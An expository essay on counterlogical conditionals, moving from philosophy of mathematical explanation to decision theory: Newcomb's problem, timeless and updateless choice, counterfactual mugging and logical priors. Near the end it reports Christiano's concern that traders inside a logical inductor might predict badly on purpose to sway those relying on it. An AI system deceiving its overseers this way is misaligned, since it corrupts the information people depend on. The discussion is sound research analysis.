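Opponents reply that some conditionals with impossible antecedents are false. For example, it is impossible to square the circle, which means constructing a square with the same area as a given circle using only a compass and straightedge. Suppose that Thomas Hobbes had secretly done it. It seems false that sick children in the mountains of South America would have cared, and true that they would not have.

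Williamson attributes such judgements to a fallible rule of thumb that people apply without reflection. One habit that would produce them is rejecting "if A, then not B" after accepting "if A, then B". The habit is safe when A is possible, since even opponents of the standard theory can agree that both conditionals are true only if A is impossible. Squaring the circle is impossible, so people who applied the habit to it would make a mistake without noticing.

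He also denies that his view makes these conditionals uninformative. Suppose somebody wonders whether Plato and Socrates were the same man, and a trusted friend says that if they had been, 2 + 2 would have been 5. The listener knows that 2 + 2 could not have been 5, and infers that Plato could not have been Socrates. This is a good reply, but the listener learns only that the antecedent is impossible, whereas somebody who hears the engineer's conditional is supposed to learn something about the robot.

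Some philosophers need false counterlogicals for other reasons. Those who think numbers do not exist still want to use mathematics in physics. One strategy is to ask what would be true if numbers existed and the physical world were just as it is. If they also think numbers could not have existed, every answer is true on the standard theory, and the strategy fails.

Many opponents therefore add impossible worlds to the possible ones, including worlds where the digit is odd, which allows a counterlogical to be false. But adding these worlds doesn't settle which of them is most like ours. In one, the digit is odd and the robot turns right. In another, the digit is odd, but the robot's circuits do exactly what they actually did, and it turns left. The engineer's conditional is true only if the first world is more like ours than the second.

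### Changing one mathematical fact and following its effects

Baron, Colyvan and Ripley (2017), in *How Mathematics Can Make a Difference*, propose a method for deciding what changes and what stays the same. They take cases where a mathematical fact seems to explain a physical one, assume that certain counterlogicals about these cases are true, and ask what we would have to hold fixed for them to be true.

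In their view, evaluating any counterfactual takes three steps. Suppose Suzy threw a rock and broke a bottle, and we ask what would have happened if she had not thrown it. We hold some facts fixed, perhaps everything up to just before the throw. We make the antecedent true, so that Suzy keeps the rock. Then we work out how this affects the facts we did not hold fixed, and find that the bottle stays whole.

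Holding too much fixed when we suppose a mathematical fact were different leads to nonsense. If 5 + 7 were 13 and also still 12, then 12 would equal 13, 0 would equal 1, and all numbers would be equal. Baron and colleagues compare this to arguing that if John had worn his blue jacket instead of his green one, green would have been blue.

Baron and colleagues argue that we can suppose something mathematically impossible without imagining a change in what the words mean. For example, people can ask what would follow if the Riemann hypothesis were true and what would follow if it were false. One of these suppositions is impossible, but people make both while using the words in their usual sense. This is a reply to the objection that we cannot really suppose that 17 has other factors, and only imagine using the word "17" for a different number.

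Their main case concerns North American cicadas, some of which emerge every 13 years and others every 17. The usual explanation is that prime numbers have few factors. A cicada with a 14-year cycle would coincide with predators that have cycles of 1, 2, 7 or 14 years, whereas a 13-year cicada meets only those with cycles of 1 or 13. Ecological conditions limit the cicadas to between 12 and 18 years. Baron and colleagues want it to be true that if 13 had also had the factors 2 and 6, these cicadas would not have 13-year cycles. The method runs as follows:

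1. Hold fixed the correspondence between whole numbers and the cicadas' life cycles in years.
2. Change the factors of 13 while holding the rest of arithmetic fixed.
3. If a contradiction results, hold less of arithmetic fixed and try again. Stop at the largest part that can stay without a contradiction. Here they replace multiplication with an operation that gives the same answers except that 2 times 6 is 13.
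4. Follow the change into the physical world. Thirteen years now divide into six two-year periods, so a 13-year cicada meets predators with two-year and six-year cycles. Thirteen years is no longer a good length, and the cicadas do not evolve it.

The method also rejects the conditionals that Baron and colleagues want to reject. If 12 had had the extra factors 5 and 7, a 12-year cycle would have been even worse than it is, so the 13-year cicadas would have stayed as they are. They would also have stayed the same if 13 had had the factors 19 and 23, since no predators have cycles that long.

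They then put the facts into structural equations, which causal modellers use to show how the value of one variable depends on others. Each variable is 1 if a statement is true and 0 if it is false. One variable, S, says that neither 13 nor 17 shares a factor with 2 or 3. Its equation is

S = min(P, Q, R),

where P says that 13 is prime, Q says that 17 is prime, and R states the general fact about primes that connects them to S. Further equations lead from S to a variable T, which says that cicadas evolve cycles of 13 and 17 years. To suppose that S is false, we set it to 0, ignore its own equation and recalculate everything that depends on it. T then becomes 0. Removing the predator with a two-year cycle also changes T to 0, and by the same calculation. The equations don't distinguish the mathematical change from the biological one.

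In the second, simpler case, honeybees build hexagonal cells because hexagons divide a surface into equal areas with the least total perimeter. Let A be this geometrical fact, B the evolutionary pressure to store the most honey with the least wax, and C the bees building hexagons. Then C = min(A, B), so setting A to 0 makes C 0.

The parity machine fits this scheme. The robot's turn is the digit's parity plus the variable e for a hardware fault, and the toy car always turns left. Changing the parity changes the robot's turn but not the car's, which is the difference the engineer had in mind.

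### How far the change spreads

The altered multiplication soon causes trouble. Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Counter Countermathematical Explanations*, points out that it still makes 2 times 2 equal 4, 2 times 3 equal 6 and 3 times 4 equal 12. Write ⊗ for the new operation. Then

2 ⊗ (2 ⊗ 3) = 2 ⊗ 6 = 13, but (2 ⊗ 2) ⊗ 3 = 4 ⊗ 3 = 12.

The product of 2, 2 and 3 is therefore both 12 and 13. This is a contradiction only if ⊗ is associative, meaning that it makes no difference where the brackets go. Baron and colleagues could give up associativity, and ⊗ would be consistent. But they could not then claim, as they do, that ⊗ preserves the theorems of ordinary multiplication except where the change to 13 requires otherwise. Kasirzadeh notes that the theorem that every whole number above 1 has exactly one prime factorisation would also fail, and much of number theory relies on it.

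Baron and colleagues anticipate a worry like this and reply that we need to remove only the contradictions that matter to the conditional in question. For example, when we suppose that Suzy kept the rock, we don't ask how this fits with everything that had led her to throw it. That seems fair in Suzy's case, because we have a good idea of which earlier facts are irrelevant to the bottle, but it is less clear which parts of arithmetic are irrelevant to a cicada.

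There is also more than one way for 13 not to be prime. Kasirzadeh suggests that 13 might have had only the factor 1. It would then not have been prime, but a 13-year cycle would have been at least as safe from predators as before, and the cicadas would have kept it. This world seems no further from ours than the one where 13 gains the factors 2 and 6. She suspects that Baron and colleagues chose the altered multiplication because it gives the answer they wanted. Unlike Williamson, she can agree that the conditional about Hobbes and the caring children is false. She objects that nobody has a principled way to evaluate the counterlogicals that are supposed to explain things.

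We could instead accept the contradictions, since some logics allow certain contradictions to be true without everything else following from them. Kasirzadeh replies that we would still need a reason to count "13 is prime and not prime" among the contradictions that can be true in this way.

The parity machine avoids one of these difficulties. If the digit is 4, there are five odd digits it could have been instead, but the robot would turn right for any of them. But the robot calculates the digit through a long series of small sums, and if the program and the position stay the same, at least one of those sums must also have a different answer. The robot does each sum with transistors, whose behaviour is determined by the laws of physics and the starting voltages. We could let the changed sum alter the voltages, but then the same sum might come out differently in every calculator and cash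 register. If we leave the voltages unchanged, the robot turns left even though the digit is odd.

Baron and colleagues face this problem with the cicadas. If they held fixed every correspondence between numbers and physical quantities, a change to arithmetic might turn the inverse square law into an inverse cube law, and there would be no galaxies and so no cicadas. They therefore hold fixed only the correspondence between numbers and life cycles, and let the others break. For the robot, we would hold fixed only the correspondence between the digit's parity and the robot's turn. The engineer's conditional is then true, but only because we have already decided that the turn must depend on the digit. Baron and colleagues acknowledge that they do not justify this choice, and leave that to anyone who wants to defend the conditionals.

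### Facts that depend on mathematics alone

Another drawback of the equations is that they make dependence on mathematics very common. Suppose a train leaves at two o'clock, travels 10 kilometres at 10 kilometres an hour, and arrives at three. Had 10 divided by 10 been 2, it would presumably have arrived at four. Yet the arithmetic only describes what the engine and the rails are doing. In *The Narrow Ontic Counterfactual Account of Distinctively Mathematical Explanation*, Povich tries to separate such cases from ones where the mathematics alone explains the outcome.

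One of Povich's examples is Terry, who fails to untie his shoelace because it contains a trefoil knot, which cannot be turned into a plain loop. Terry's failure depends on this mathematical fact and on the empirical fact that his lace contains a trefoil knot. Povich includes the empirical fact in the description of what needs explaining, which is then Terry's failure to untie *the trefoil knot* in his shoelace. In the first version of his account, an explanation is distinctively mathematical if it shows that a physical fact, described in this narrow way, counterfactually depends only on a mathematical one.

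This version fails if a bus hits Terry before he starts, because he would not have untied his trefoil knot even if trefoil knots could be untied. Povich therefore requires the dependence to hold in every possible world where the fact to be explained exists. The fact that the trefoil knot in Terry's lace is not a plain loop passes this test, but his failure to untie it does not. The amended account also gets the direction of explanation right. If Terry untied his lace, we can infer that it did not contain a trefoil knot, but knot theory does not explain why it didn't. In some worlds, his lace would have had the same non-trefoil knot even if trefoils could be untied.

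The parity machine's left turn, as ordinarily described, is like the train's arrival because it depends on the wiring and the motor as well as on the digit. For the fact to depend on the digit alone, we have to describe the event as the left turn of a robot that correctly computes this digit's parity and turns accordingly. That leaves nothing physical to vary, but the description now includes the claim that the robot computes parity, and philosophers disagree about what makes such a claim true. Povich assumes that counterlogicals can be false and relies on Baron and colleagues for a way to evaluate them, so Kasirzadeh's objection applies here as well. He also says that his account is incomplete until someone explains how a physical fact can depend on a mathematical one at all.

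### Where an agent should alter its picture of the world

An agent making a choice has to evaluate counterlogicals about itself. If its program is deterministic, only one of its options is the program's actual output, so supposing that it takes another means supposing that a mathematical fact is different. Anna Salamon's post *Decision theory* (2009) describes three ways to model this supposition. All three use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal diagrams, in which each variable has arrows coming from its parents, the variables that directly influence it.

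To suppose that a variable has a certain value, we set it to that value, ignore its parents, and leave the other probabilities in the diagram as they were. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Computer Scientists* gives the rule as a formula. If we set variable j to the value xⱼ, then for any assignment of values that agrees with this,

P(x₁, …, xₙ | do(Xⱼ = xⱼ)) = the product of P(xᵢ | parents of Xᵢ) over all i except j.

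Only variables downstream of the altered one can change. Arbital illustrates this with toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection that cats carry and that, for the example, is supposed to make people fonder of cats. Somebody is deciding whether to pet a cat that a vet has found to be free of the parasite, so petting it can't cause the infection. They have a 10 per cent chance of already being infected, but would raise this to 20 per cent on learning that they had petted a cat. Being free of the parasite is worth $100 and petting the cat is worth $1. People who treat their own act as news expect $81 if they pet the cat and at least $90 if they don't, so they don't pet it. If we alter the act and leave its causes as they were, petting gives $91 and not petting gives $90.

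The choice of variable matters in Newcomb's problem. A predictor called Omega offers an agent two boxes. Box A contains $1,000. Box B contains $1 million if Omega predicted that the agent would take only box B, and is otherwise empty. Omega has already made the prediction and filled the boxes. Suppose its predictions are right 99 per cent of the time, whatever the agent does.

In causal decision theory, the agent considers changing its physical act. The prediction was made before the act and isn't caused by it, so the chance p that box B is full is the same for every option the agent considers. Taking both boxes is therefore always worth $1,000 more than taking only box B.

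Salamon's next option is to alter the physical circuitry between the agent's senses and its actions. If Omega made its prediction by scanning that circuitry, both the act and the prediction depend on it. Taking one box is then worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000.

Finally, the agent could alter a logical node, a variable that stands for the output of the abstract computation the agent carries out. Arrows run from this node to both the agent's act and Omega's prediction, because Omega predicts by working out the same computation's output. The expected payoffs are again $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing.

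| What the agent alters | Taking one box | Taking both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Its act | p × $1,000,000 | p × $1,000,000 + $1,000 |
| Its innards | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Its computation's output | $990,000 | $11,000 |

Altering the innards and altering the computation's output give different results when nobody scans the agent. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players get $2 each if both cooperate and $1 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets $3 and the other gets nothing. Salamon considers an opponent, Clippy, who cannot examine the agent but may be running the same algorithm. The agent's circuits don't affect Clippy's, so an agent that alters its innards treats Clippy's move as fixed and gains $1 by defecting. An agent that alters the computation's output expects Clippy to make the same move if they share an algorithm, in which case cooperating gains $1.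 If they share one with probability q, and Clippy's move is otherwise independent, the expected gain from cooperating is q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 dollars, so that agent should cooperate when q is more than a half.

The logical node comes from timeless decision theory. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, a summary of the theory, Yudkowsky says an agent should choose as though it controlled the output of the abstract computation. Functional decision theory, which he later developed with Soares, uses the same kind of node for the agent's decision function.

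Yudkowsky argues that causal diagrams need logical nodes even when nobody is making a choice. His example is two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, working on the same sum. An observer could know the complete physical state of both without yet knowing the answer, and still expect the two displays to agree. Causal diagrams normally represent such a correlation with an uncertain common cause. Here the observer has no uncertainty about the physical causes, so the node has to stand for the answer to the sum. This is a strong argument for including mathematical variables in a model of someone's beliefs, but it doesn't show that an agent should treat its own output as something it can set.

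The right choice in Newcomb's problem remains controversial, especially when the boxes are transparent and the agent can see the million. Taking both boxes then guarantees $1,000 more than taking one. But as *On Functional Decision Theory* explains, nearly everyone who takes one box leaves with a million, while most people who take both leave with $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares judge a pattern of behaviour by how well it serves the agents who follow it, so they conclude that taking one box is rational even here.

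### What a "platonic" computation is and where it resides

Salamon called the logical node the output of a "Platonic" algorithm, and readers of her post argued about what this meant. One compared platonic computations to phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things released. Another suggested dropping the word "platonic" and defining a computation as an input to a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Someone then asked where to find the machine that runs in both the agent's head and Omega's. The reply was that it makes no sense to ask where a mathematical abstraction is.

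The researcher Vladimir Nesov thought it did make sense. People always observe mathematics somewhere, in a head or on a computer, and he saw no need for a hidden realm to explain why these processes agree. We can say that two plants are alike without calling them copies of a platonic plant. We mean only that somebody has compared them and found that they match. Nesov proposed using physics to relate the process in the agent's head directly to the one in Omega's. Wei Dai, whose own decision theory also uses platonic computations, suggested instead that mathematics might be all there is, and asked why anyone would infer a physical world as well.

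A narrower disagreement, over whether a node stands for a function or a procedure, matters more to the diagrams. Nesov took a platonic computation to be whatever a program means mathematically, roughly the function from its inputs to its outputs. He objected that nobody may ever be able to tell whether two programs compute the same function. Another commenter answered that Yudkowsky meant something more like the abstract procedure a brain goes through, as opposed to the movements of its particles. Two robots that reach the same digits by different formulas share a node if it stands for a function, but not if it stands for a procedure. We can draw a diagram without settling where computations reside, but we have to decide which physical processes the node's arrows lead to.

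### A box that displays an exclusive-or

Once a mathematical variable is in the diagram, we also have to decide which other mathematical facts change with it. Yudkowsky's early answer was that another computation depends on the agent's computation if, given what we currently know, supposing different outputs for the agent's computation lets us infer new facts about the other computation's output. The philosopher Gary Drescher's post *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)* (2010) shows a problem with this answer.

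Omega again offers transparent boxes, with $1,000 in box A. Omega uses two devices. One is an infallible simulator that outputs D, which is 1 if the agent would take only box B on seeing a million dollars in it, and 0 if the agent would take both boxes. The other examines a remote digit of pi at a randomly chosen position and outputs E, which is 1 if the digit is zero and 0 otherwise. The agent knows the position but can't calculate the digit, so it gives E = 1 a probability of 10 per cent. Omega puts the million in box B if exactly one of D and E is 1, so the agent can tell the exclusive-or of D and E by seeing whether the money is there.

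The agent sees the million, so it knows that D and E differ. If it supposes it takes one box, D is 1 and it can infer that the digit is not zero. If it supposes it takes both, D is 0 and it can infer that the digit is zero. The digit therefore depends on the agent's choice by Yudkowsky's definition. Now suppose that somebody will also pay the agent $10 million if the digit is zero.

| Supposed choice | D | E, by inference | From the boxes | For the digit | Total |
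|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One box | 1 | 0 | $1,000,000 | nothing | $1,000,000 |
| Both boxes | 0 | 1 | $1,001,000 | $10,000,000 | $11,001,000 |

The agent therefore takes both boxes in order to make the digit zero. This is a mistake, because nobody can choose a digit of pi. Among many agents, each with its own random position, the digit is zero for about a tenth, whatever they are disposed to do. Those who would take one box on seeing the million find it there nine times in ten. If they take both boxes when box B is empty, they average $900,100 from the boxes. Those who would always take both find the million one time in ten and average $101,000. The agent with the bonus makes the same error as the person who won't pet the cat. Both treat what a choice would indicate as something it would cause.

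### Proposed repairs

One of the two ideas in Yudkowsky's reply was to draw a complete diagram of mathematics, with arrows showing which mathematical facts make others true. We could then alter D and leave E alone, provided that arrows run from D and E to their exclusive-or and not from D and the exclusive-or to E. But any two of these three facts determine the third, and logic gives no reason to prefer one direction. One commenter added that a diagram of entailments would be full of circles. Drescher also asked why, if we had a general method for mathematical counterfactuals, we would not use it directly to work out what the agent gets for each choice. That would make the rest of the theory unnecessary.

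Yudkowsky preferred the other idea, to treat mathematical facts that an agent learns by observation differently from those it learns by reasoning. The agent's only evidence that D and E differ is what it saw in a box. The contents of the box are a physical variable, with arrows leading to it from D and E. Altering the agent's output changes D and the contents of the box but not E, so an agent that expects the digit not to be zero concludes that box B would have been empty had it been disposed to take both boxes. Yudkowsky generalised this into the rule that once the agent's computation has finished somewhere in the physical world, whatever its result affects is physically downstream of it.

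The rule also gives answers that seem right in two other cases. Suppose Omega tells an agent that it and "Agent X" will make the same move in the prisoner's dilemma, and Agent X is a piece of paper with "Defect" written on it. The agent shouldn't cooperate in the hope that the paper will change. Omega found the match by simulating the agent and comparing the result with the paper, so its report depends on both. Changing the agent's output would change the report but not the paper. But if the agent had studied two programs and proved that they must agree, without learning what either returns, the link between their outputs would remain.

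Drescher doubted that anyone can draw the line between reasoning and observation. A user who reads "true" on the screen of an automatic theorem prover has made an observation, but should surely be able to treat the result as mathematics. Omega could also calculate from the laws of physics and the starting state of the universe that box B will contain a million dollars, and tell the agent this as a theorem. An agent with its eyes shut could then infer the digit from its choice as before. Drescher also objected that the rule seems circular, because it applies to facts that depend on the agent's decision, and the diagram was supposed to show which facts those are.

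Yudkowsky conceded that the rule looked ad hoc and hoped it would turn out to be a special case of something more elegant. Jessica Taylor responds to such difficulties by looking for alternatives to logical counterfactuals.

The parity machine's turn is also an exclusive-or, of the digit's parity and the fault. Someone who has seen the robot turn left and holds that turn fixed could infer that if the digit had been odd, the hardware would have failed, though nobody thinks the digit affects the hardware. We know that the calculation and any fault come before the turn and help to produce it, so we draw arrows from both to the turn. The mathematical facts in Drescher's problem have no such order, since none happens before another.

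A general method would need a rule that does for mathematical facts what time and mechanism do for physical events. Given everything an agent has proved and observed, the rule would have to determine which mathematical facts get their own nodes and which way the arrows between them run, without assuming what the agent's output affects. Neither of Yudkowsky's proposals provides such a rule, and Baron and colleagues' method leaves the choice to whoever is asking the question. With an arrow from the digit to the turn, the diagram gives the right answer for the engineer's conditional, but we drew that arrow because we already took the robot to be computing the digit.

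## Learning a mathematical fact from a physical device

People who use a calculator reason from a physical event to a mathematical fact, the reverse of the engineer, who reasoned from the digit to the robot's turn. Suppose Q is a formula for a whole number, and the formula is too long for an agent to work out. The agent wants to know whether the number is even. It has no reason to favour either answer, so it gives each a probability of 50 per cent. It then types Q into an old calculator that gives the right answer 99 per cent of the time and makes its errors at random.

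| Q | Display | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| even | "even" | 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495 |
| even | "odd" | 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 |
| odd | "even" | 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 |
| odd | "odd" | 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495 |

If the display shows "even", only two rows remain, and the agent's new probability that Q is even is

0.495 / (0.495 + 0.005) = 0.99.

A doctor would do the same calculation for a medical test, but here two of the four rows describe something impossible, because Q could not have been even in one case and odd in another. The agent keeps all four rows because it doesn't know which two to delete. The 0.5 reflects how little arithmetic the agent has done, and the 0.01 is the calculator's fault rate. The agent could estimate that rate by testing the calculator on formulas it can work out itself, though this assumes the calculator is as reliable for Q as for easier formulas.

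A second run that also shows "even" raises the probability to 0.9801/0.9802, or about 99.99 per cent. If the second run shows "odd", the two readings cancel out and the probability returns to 50 per cent.

### What to write where the display shows "odd"

Vladimir Nesov built a thought experiment on these numbers. An agent is taking a test that asks whether Q is even. The calculator shows "even", and the agent writes that down. Omega, whom the agent can trust completely, then asks it to consider the situation in which the calculator, given the same formula on the same occasion, showed "odd". In that situation, Omega will write on the answer sheet whatever the agent orders, regardless of what the agent there would have written. Should the agent order "even" or "odd"?

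The argument for "even" is that Q is the same number whatever a calculator displays. The agent is 99 per cent sure that Q is even, so it should conclude that a calculator showing "odd" is probably wrong.

The case for writing "odd" uses the probabilities in the table from before the agent looked at the display. The rows where the display shows "odd" have a total probability of 0.5, of which 0.495 belongs to rows where Q is odd. A plan to write "odd" on those sheets is therefore right in 99 per cent of such cases. This is updateless choice, which means choosing a whole policy from a fixed prior without first updating on observations. An updateless agent uses its reading of "even" to select which part of the policy to carry out, but not to change the probabilities by which it judges the policy.

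Both sides agree that Q doesn't vary with the display. They disagree about how much weight the agent should still give to the possibility that Q is odd. Suppose the agent counts how often its order would produce a correct sheet. The calculator shows "odd" on 1 per cent of runs if Q is even and on 99 per cent if Q is odd.

| Weight on "Q is odd" | Score for ordering "even" | Score for ordering "odd" |
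|---|---|---|
| 0.01, after the reading | 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 | 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099 |
| 0.5, before the reading | 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 | 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495 |

With the updated weight, the agent is indifferent between "odd" and "even" if it cares how many runs its order affects. If it cares only about whether the order is correct, it prefers "even". In both cases, it prefers "odd" only if it goes back to a higher weight.

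Nesov says that the order applies to all possible worlds that fit the description. But if Q is even, it is even in all of those worlds, so the case for "odd" depends on assigning 0.495 to situations that could not have occurred. The case would be much easier to accept if Omega applied one standing order to a thousand different formulas, about half of them odd, because there would then be actual sheets on which "odd" was correct.

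We can test the disagreement by replacing the calculator reading with a proof. Suppose the agent has proved that Q is even by a method that fails once in a trillion times. In the other situation, it has only a calculator that shows "odd" and is wrong one time in ten. With the old weight of one half, "odd" is right on 90 per cent of the sheets in that situation, and Nesov accepts that an updateless agent should still order that answer. With the updated weight, the answers no longer tie, and "even" scores about a hundred billion times higher.

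Replacing the calculator with a proof doesn't settle the dispute. Nesov concludes that even a proof gives knowledge only about the situation in which somebody carried it out, because an agent checks it with a brain or a computer, either of which can make mistakes. This holds even though a proof shows why Q has to be even, and so may seem to apply everywhere. Most people would probably rather give up the updateless answer than order Omega to write down something they have just disproved. If they do, they should also give it up for the calculator, or say how reliable evidence must be before it applies to other situations.

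The puzzle doesn't depend on Q being mathematical. A coin in a sealed box and a scanner that is right 99 per cent of the time produce the same table, as long as we stipulate that the coin landed the same way in both situations, which we don't have to do for a formula.

### Paying because of how a coin might have landed

An order on an imaginary answer sheet costs the agent nothing, but *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) describes a case where updateless choice costs money. Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if Omega predicts that the agent would have paid the $100 on tails. The coin has landed tails, Omega is asking for the $100, and the encounter will have no other consequences.

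An agent that updates on seeing tails loses $100 by paying and nothing by refusing, so it refuses. Judged from before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950,

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. An agent that knew of the game in advance could sign a contract to forfeit $1,000 if it refused to pay. Nesov rules this out by having the agent learn of the game only after the toss.

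Yudkowsky (2016), in *Updateless decision theories*, describes a policy as a mapping from sense inputs to actions, and notes that in ordinary problems updateless theories recommend the same actions as updating does. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, write one version, due to Wei Dai, as choosing the policy π that maximises

Eₚ(u | the agent's policy is π),

where u is the agent's utility and p is its prior, which stays the same whatever the agent observes. The rule differs from updating only when what the agent does after one observation affects its payoff after another. In the mugging it does, because Omega predicts what the agent would do on tails and pays accordingly on heads.

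One argument for paying uses a symmetrical game, in which Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands and then pays $10,000 if the agent would also have paid on the other side. Agents that ignore the other side get nothing, and agents that consider it get $9,900 every time. This is good evidence that what an agent would have done can matter, but the agent that pays in this game also collects, whereas the agent that pays on tails in the original game gets nothing back.

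Commenters on Nesov's post also imagined a being called No-mega, who pays $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If p is the chance of meeting No-mega instead of Omega, paying is the better policy only when 4,950(1 − p) > 10,000p, or p is below about 33 per cent. An agent that has already met Omega knows it isn't facing No-mega. But an updateless agent doesn't update its prior on that knowledge, so whether it pays depends on how likely it initially thought it was to meet each being.

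### A digit of pi as the coin

In a follow-up, *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, Nesov replaces the coin with the 10,000th decimal digit of pi. Omega announces that the digit is 8 and asks for $100. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have paid $10,000 to an agent that would have given up $100 if it were even.

Before doing any calculation, the agent gives "odd" a probability of 50 per cent, so it can treat the digit like a coin toss. If q is its current probability that the digit is odd, committing to play the game is worth q × $10,000 − (1 − q) × $100. This value falls quickly as the agent learns about the digit.

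| What the agent knows | q | Value of committing to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the digit | 0.5 | $4,950 |
| One reading of "even" from the 99 per cent calculator | 0.01 | $1 |
| Two such readings | about 0.0001 | about −$99 |
| A proof that the digit is even | 0 | −$100 |

Pi and the game stay the same from one row to the next. The agent stops being willing to pay $100 because it gives less weight to the case where it would collect $10,000.

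The post *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) uses this to argue that the agent should pay even when it has a proof. Suppose an AI that can't compute the digit has to write a program to play the game in its place, and the program will have time to compute it. The AI only has to decide whether the program should pay if asked, which amounts to accepting or refusing a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. An AI that is willing to bet on digits of pi will accept, and will write a program that pays. If the digit is even, however, the program has to hand over $100 because of a fact that it finds as certain as 2 + 2 = 4.

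Omega must also determine what the agent would have done if the digit had been different. For a coin, Omega can run the agent's program with "tails" as its input. For a digit, Nesov suggests altering the program. For example, the 10,001st digit of pi is 5, so an agent whose code contains the rule "if Pi(10001) is even, pay $100" never pays. Omega replaces the test with "true", runs the altered code and finds that it pays. There is no contradiction, because the altered code is a different program.

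Wei Dai asked whether Nesov would also pay if the game depended on whether 0 is even. Omega would then have to work out what the agent would do if 0 were odd, and Dai argued that this question has no objective answer. The result would depend on how Omega was programmed, and an agent that knew the code could rewrite itself to get the reward. Nesov replied that the two cases differ in degree. An agent's knowledge of a remote digit comes from one procedure, which is easy to find and replace, whereas its knowledge that 0 is even affects much more of its thinking. That seems right, but it makes the counterfactual depend on how the agent stores its knowledge, so Omega could reach different answers for two agents with the same beliefs.

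Dai also offered a justification for paying that doesn't treat a mathematical truth as something that could have been otherwise. An agent whose digit procedure returns "even" might be the original, in which case the digit is even, or the altered copy that Omega is running, in which case the digit is odd. Since the agent can't tell which it is, it doesn't know the digit and should pay. Its procedure is like the unreliable calculator, with Omega's tampering as the source of error.

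A commenter on the 2012 post objected that if the digit is odd, an agent that checks it will find that it is odd, so there is no answer to what the agent would do after verifying that it is even. Another suggested that Omega could predict the agent's action by checking which has the shorter proof, "if the digit is even, the agent pays" or "if the digit is even, the agent refuses". If the digit is odd, both are provable, since anything follows from a falsehood. This method works if the agent's code is simple and the digit is hard to compute. But if there is a very short proof that the digit is odd, both conditionals have short proofs for reasons unrelated to the agent, and Omega can no longer tell what the agent would do by comparing them.

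### A prior that does not learn while it thinks

In *Open problem*, Benson-Tilsen argues that learning the digit causes a problem because it changes what the agent cares about. An agent that can't rule out either parity has to trade off gains in odd-digit worlds against losses in even-digit ones, using weights that Benson-Tilsen calls a caring measure. After a proof that the digit is even, the agent gives the odd-digit worlds no weight. Its goals are therefore different before and after the proof, so it has a reason to limit in advance what it can do afterwards.

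With coins, an agent can avoid this conflict by choosing its policy from the prior it had before the toss. For mathematics, it would need a prior that stays ignorant of mathematical facts while it works out the consequences of its policies. But working out the consequences takes computation, and computation produces mathematical facts. Benson-Tilsen calls the missing object a thin logical prior and asks that it meet four conditions:

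- **Updateless.** Spending longer on computing the prior must not build in new mathematical facts. A prior builds in a fact when it starts to penalise worlds for violating it.
- **Knowledge of policies.** The prior must know, in some sense, what would follow from each policy the agent could adopt.
- **Learning from computations.** However much computing time the agent has, it must be able to use the results.
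- **Thin, not small.** A small prior is a finite set of beliefs that the agent computes once and then uses to decide which computations to run next. Such an agent is probably stable, but we could say little about it except that it does whatever seemed best at that one moment.

The agent must learn from computations without letting the results change its prior. It could do this by keeping a separate list of results. For example, the agent with the calculator can record "the display showed 'even'". To find out what it would have believed if the display had shown 'odd', it uses the other two rows of the table.

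Benson-Tilsen suggests two types of mathematical object that might do the job. The simpler one is a probability distribution over infinite sequences of 0s and 1s, where each sequence assigns a truth value to every sentence. The other is a function that takes a finite list o of results of computations and returns a distribution P[o], the agent's best guess about what is true if computations behave as o specifies. The two come to the same thing if adding a result ψ to the list always works like ordinary conditioning:

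P[o with ψ added](φ) = P[o](φ and ψ) / P[o](ψ).

The function is more general because it need not satisfy this equation. Supposing a result could therefore have a different effect from learning it, just as altering a variable in a causal diagram can have a different effect from observing it.

A logical inductor, which prices sentences so that no efficient trader can exploit it, is not a suitable candidate, even though its early prices don't reflect the values of remote digits. Benson-Tilsen explains why using a close relative, the universal inductor. According to *Universal Inductors*, this is a full probability distribution at every stage, and no theorem prover feeds it results. We condition it on some axioms to get probabilities for arithmetic sentences.

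Suppose we condition a logical inductor on just enough axioms to define the binary digit of pi at position 10¹⁰⁰. At stage 10, the probability that the digit is 0 is around 50 per cent. By about stage 10¹⁰⁰, the probability is close to 0 or 1, even though the axioms are the same, because the traders have had time to compute the digit and their trades have moved the price. The digit was never added to a list of results, so we can't remove it from one. Once a computation has returned 0, we can't get a sensible answer about what the inductor would have believed if the computation had returned 1.

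Scott Garrabrant's *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* describes a related difficulty. His agent uses a universal inductor to choose a policy that maps the output of a theorem prover to an action. Garrabrant had hoped that the inductor would be uncertain about a digit of pi because it doesn't know which axioms are true. But a short program generates all the digits of pi, while a sequence that matches pi for a long time and then departs from it is more complex. A powerful inductor therefore predicts the digits from the pattern alone, without knowing any axioms. Its uncertainty about which theory it is in doesn't give the agent the uncertainty it needed about the output of a computation.

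Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, commented on Benson-Tilsen's post that the traders' hidden learning is an important problem, but that he would rather study it as a problem about belief than about decisions. Some traders might be programs with their own goals that predict badly on purpose to influence whoever relies on the prices. We therefore can't fully trust a logical inductor at any finite time, even after it has run long enough to learn every logical fact we know. Benson-Tilsen had worried that what counts as a good thin prior might depend on human judgement. Christiano agreed, but expected a solution to exist if we ask only for a prior that isn't actively bad. Benson-Tilsen replied that the version about belief is probably more widely useful. He had found the decision problem compelling because of the apparent paradox that a caring measure ought to stay fixed but has to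 change as the agent learns mathematics.

### Later attempts

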